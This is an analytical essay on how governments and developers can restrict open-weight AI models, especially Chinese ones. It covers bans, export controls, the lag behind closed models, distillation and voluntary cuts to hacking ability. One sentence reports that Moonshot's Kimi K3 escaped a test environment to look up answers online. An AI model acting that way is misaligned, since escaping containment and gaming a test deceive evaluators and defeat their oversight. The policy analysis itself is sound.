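The defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or by firms tied to High Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek. The law also bars contractors from using that AI on Pentagon contracts. For other Chinese developers, it only required the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The secretary can make exceptions for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical work. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, mentions a similar instruction to the Director of National Intelligence.

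*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar every federal agency from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The Senate's draft of the next defence law names ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Huawei, and extends to "derivative models" that others have made from theirs. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

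If a ban does not cover derivative models, an agency could defeat its purpose by accident. For example, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and a government office that bought the tool might never learn this.

The U.S. government has so far avoided restricting private companies' use of Chinese AI models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 officials were considering security warnings and limits on government purchases instead of an outright ban. By November they were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Companies could still use the models under this rule, but it might embarrass some into switching.

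The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says listing them would effectively block American access to their technology. That seems doubtful, because the list restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on the list and still published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August.

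Another proposal, drafted by Senate negotiators, would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Both powers would work well on a model that a company runs on its own servers, but once a model's weights are public, the government would have to find everyone who has a copy.

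The European Union already imposes duties of this kind. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. The act exempts open models from some of the documentation unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks.

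### An app, a hosted service and a file

In January 2025, people could use DeepSeek's R1 model through a phone app, through DeepSeek's hosted service, or by downloading the weights. Italy's data protection authority soon objected to how the company handled personal data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February after the privacy regulator intervened, and the app returned in April. South Koreans who already had the app could keep using it during the suspension, as people in China could with Skype after its removal.

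None of this affected the weights, so a company in Milan could still run R1 on its own computers without sending anything to DeepSeek. This was consistent with the regulators' aim, since they wanted to protect personal data and did not object to the model itself. But removing a model's app does almost nothing to address concerns about what the model can do.

A hosted service is easy to stop. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, available to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have switched off only its own servers. Safeguards in published weights are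 also much weaker than those on a hosted service.

Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from Alibaba, but Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through American service providers. Blocking Alibaba's own servers would therefore not interrupt the agent, and the arrangement should keep customers' data away from China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says risks remain even when American companies run the models themselves, so his concern must be how the models behave, which a company can only partly test.

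### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting the publication of weights is more useful if open models would otherwise quickly match closed models' abilities. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models lag behind closed ones, using a combined index of test scores. For each open release, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

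Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Earlier flagship models had similar lags on the day of release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model at hacking, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

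The measured lag also depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 tests some time after January 2025, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably better reflect what a user would notice. Raschka points out that closed laboratories may also have reached a given score months earlier with unreleased models.

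A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China argues that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is slightly shorter than Barry's estimate, but it concerns one skill, while Barry's figure covers a range of hacking tests.

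Defenders can use these lags to fix flaws, but restricting only American developers would do little to lengthen them. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed models when it came out on 1 December. If it had been banned, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months more advanced.

### Control before and after release

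A government that wants to restrict open-weight models before their release has few developers to deal with. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, lists 18 key open-weight releases since 2023. They came from eight developers, because training a leading model takes large numbers of scarce chips. By contrast, many programmers could have written an internet calling program, so a state that stopped one company's program would soon have faced another.

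Five of the eight developers are Chinese, however, so the government best placed to limit the strongest open models is China's. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in October China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. According to the House report, Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would stop American companies from getting new versions, but they could keep the ones they had.

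| Control point | What a rule there could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers and data centres | Limit who can train a leading model or run one for millions of people | Models that already exist; small-scale use |
| Developer | Prevent or delay publication, or require tests and changes first | Weights already published; developers abroad |
| Download sites | Remove the files, so that fewer people find them | Existing copies and foreign sites |
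| Companies that host models for others | Stop most businesses from using a model | People with their own hardware |
| App stores | Keep new users from installing the developer's app | The weights |
| Users | Bind organisations that the state can inspect, such as its own departments | Use that nobody notices |

Khawam makes a similar distinction for export controls, which can still reduce the risks of open models but only at the right points.

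The table omits the network because it matters much less for models than for calls. Every internet call needs a working connection and a second person. Russia could try to block each new call with its filters, and everyone who gave up on WhatsApp made it less useful to the people who stayed. Someone with a downloaded model needs neither a connection nor anyone else's cooperation. Mozilla's report mentions East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

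Suppose a network filter blocks nine attempts in ten. A caller who gets through only one time in ten does not have a usable telephone service. But someone who wants a model needs to download it only once, and has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding within 20 independent attempts. That person can then give copies to others, who don't have to get past the filter.

Governments regain some of this power because leading models are so large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion weights. If each takes up half a byte, as in a common compressed format, the file is 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model is harder, because it takes at least 11 of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. Renting 11 chips would cost $33 an hour, assuming $3 an hour for each.

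A small criminal group could afford that, while a company with a million customers would need far more chips and have to get them from suppliers that a government can regulate. Rules on hosting companies could therefore greatly reduce American businesses' dependence on Chinese models, but they are poorly suited to stopping a few people who want to cause serious harm.

Closed laboratories can also slow the developers of open models by making their own models harder to copy. According to the House report, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They could then train on those answers, a method called distillation. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced defences in October that cut the reasoning others could extract by 90 to 99 per cent, and that it closed tens of thousands of accounts.

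Distillation needs answers in bulk, so a defence that lets a few per cent of them through can still slow the copier down a lot. This makes it more like protecting telephone revenue than guarding a secret. But Anthropic warned that copiers would move to American companies with weaker defences. It is also unclear how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress depended on distillation.

### How much leakage is too much

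The telephone companies could tolerate some customers evading the bans because they gained something from every customer who obeyed. A rule against catastrophic misuse has to be much stricter. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people want to use an open model for a serious attack, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success. If a rule leaves n of them able to try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n.

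The table's last column gives the income of a telephone monopoly with 1,000 customers, each of whom would pay $10 a month if they could not use a free calling app.

| Share of people the rule stops | People it misses | Chance of at least one successful attack | Monopoly's monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Over 99.99% | $0 |
| 95% | 50 | 39.5% | $9,500 |
| 99% | 10 | 9.6% | $9,900 |
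| 99.9% | 1 | 1% | $9,990 |

At 95 per cent, the monopoly has nearly all the income it could get, so stricter enforcement may not be worth the cost to the monopoly. The public still faces a 40 per cent chance of an attack. Going from 95 to 99 per cent raises the monopoly's income by only 4 per cent but cuts the risk of an attack by three quarters.

The people who get around the rule are likely to be more skilled or more determined than the rest, so the example probably understates the danger they pose. If each of the 50 had a 3 per cent chance of success instead of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success would be 78 per cent.

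It also assumes that the people the rule stops give up. If they go on without the model and each still has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, a rule that stops 95 per cent cuts the expected number of successful attacks from 10 to 5.25, but the chance of at least one stays above 99 per cent. So one has to ask how much the model helps people, compared with what they could use anyway, before asking how many of them a rule would stop.

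Judging a ban by the share of use it prevents, as with internet telephony, makes more sense for less serious misuse. If the harm comes from thousands of small frauds, a rule that prevents 95 per cent of them prevents most of the harm.

### The arguments for and against limits

The strongest reason to limit the publication of model weights is that nobody can undo it. If a delay proves unnecessary, people lose some months of use, but the delay can end at any time. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that the most capable models might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, and that developers could get many of those benefits by less risky means, such as giving selected researchers access.

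The House report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that attackers already use such models, but it is harder to know whether this attacker would have failed without one.

That is also the main question for opponents of limits. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to the danger from closed models and existing tools. They found that the research was mostly insufficient to determine this. The NTIA, which had opposed ACTA's 1996 request to ban calling software, reached a similar position on open weights in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended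 that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

That advice was reasonable for the models of 2024. It is weaker now for hacking, because the best open models have become far more capable at it, and the monitoring that the NTIA recommended should have led the government to reconsider. The argument about marginal risk still holds, though, since attackers can often use closed models too and would still have most of today's open ones even if publication stopped tomorrow.

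Open models also have large benefits. Lambert argues that they are the basis of scientific progress and education, which help with safety, and that they keep a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. Mozilla gives the examples of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with no real commercial market, and a Swiss consortium that has published a national model with its data and training code. People who own a copy of a model also keep it when a company changes its prices or switches a model off, as Anthropic did in June.

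Many companies use open models mainly because they are cheap. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the three most heavily used models in October were Chinese. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A sudden ban would raise costs for companies that use these models and help those that sell closed ones. The sellers of closed models have the same kind of commercial interest as the long-distance carriers behind the ACTA petition. Their safety arguments could still be right, but that interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else.

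Both sides draw lessons from earlier technologies. The House report compares Chinese models with telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees acknowledge that models are harder to trace than equipment because users can adapt and rename them. This also makes a ban harder to enforce. Mozilla compares open models with the open web browser, which kept one company from controlling access to the web.

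The telephone cases suggest that a ban on Chinese models would last longer if businesses had a good legal substitute, so the report's recommendations start with building an American alternative. Congress was working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. These measures could make it much easier for businesses to give up Kimi or Qwen. They would not keep a capable model away from criminals, who could download the American one.

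### What developers can do themselves

Developers can release a model openly and still attach conditions to it. Under the licence for Kimi K3, companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and Zhipu requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Lambert notes that many of these terms are untested in court and that users have largely ignored requirements to display a model's name. Licences can influence large companies because they have money to lose, but they will influence few people who are planning a crime.

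Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises while keeping its general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", Baptista reported. Its previous model, K3, had attracted scrutiny in August after escaping from a test environment to look up the answers online.

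To measure the effect, Moonshot trained a similar version without the cuts and gave both versions a test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

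The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because a model that writes and debugs code well can work out a good deal about how to attack code. K3.1 Pro solved 65.7 per cent of the tasks on a separate coding test, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot met its stated aim on this test. The cuts brought K3.1 Pro's score below that of DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten, so attackers gained little that they could not already download. But the aim is relative, so if DeepSeek publishes a model that is better at hacking next year, Moonshot can do the same without breaking its promise. If two developers both follow this policy, neither will raise the level of hacking ability available in open models, but a third developer that does not follow it can raise that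 level, and the other two can then match it.

Voluntary cuts to a model's abilities have two advantages over a ban. They apply in every country where people download the model, and they leave most of its uses intact. A developer can weaken one use of an AI model and keep the others, but the makers of a calling program had no similar option, because the calls that governments objected to were the program's whole purpose. A government could also require such cuts and test for them before publication, which would be a much narrower rule than a ban on open weights.

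The cuts hurt defenders, who look for the same flaws as attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at finding and exploiting flaws is probably less useful for that work. Large companies can use a closed model that is better at this, but an organisation that cannot afford one, or cannot send its code to an outside company, has to use a model it can download.
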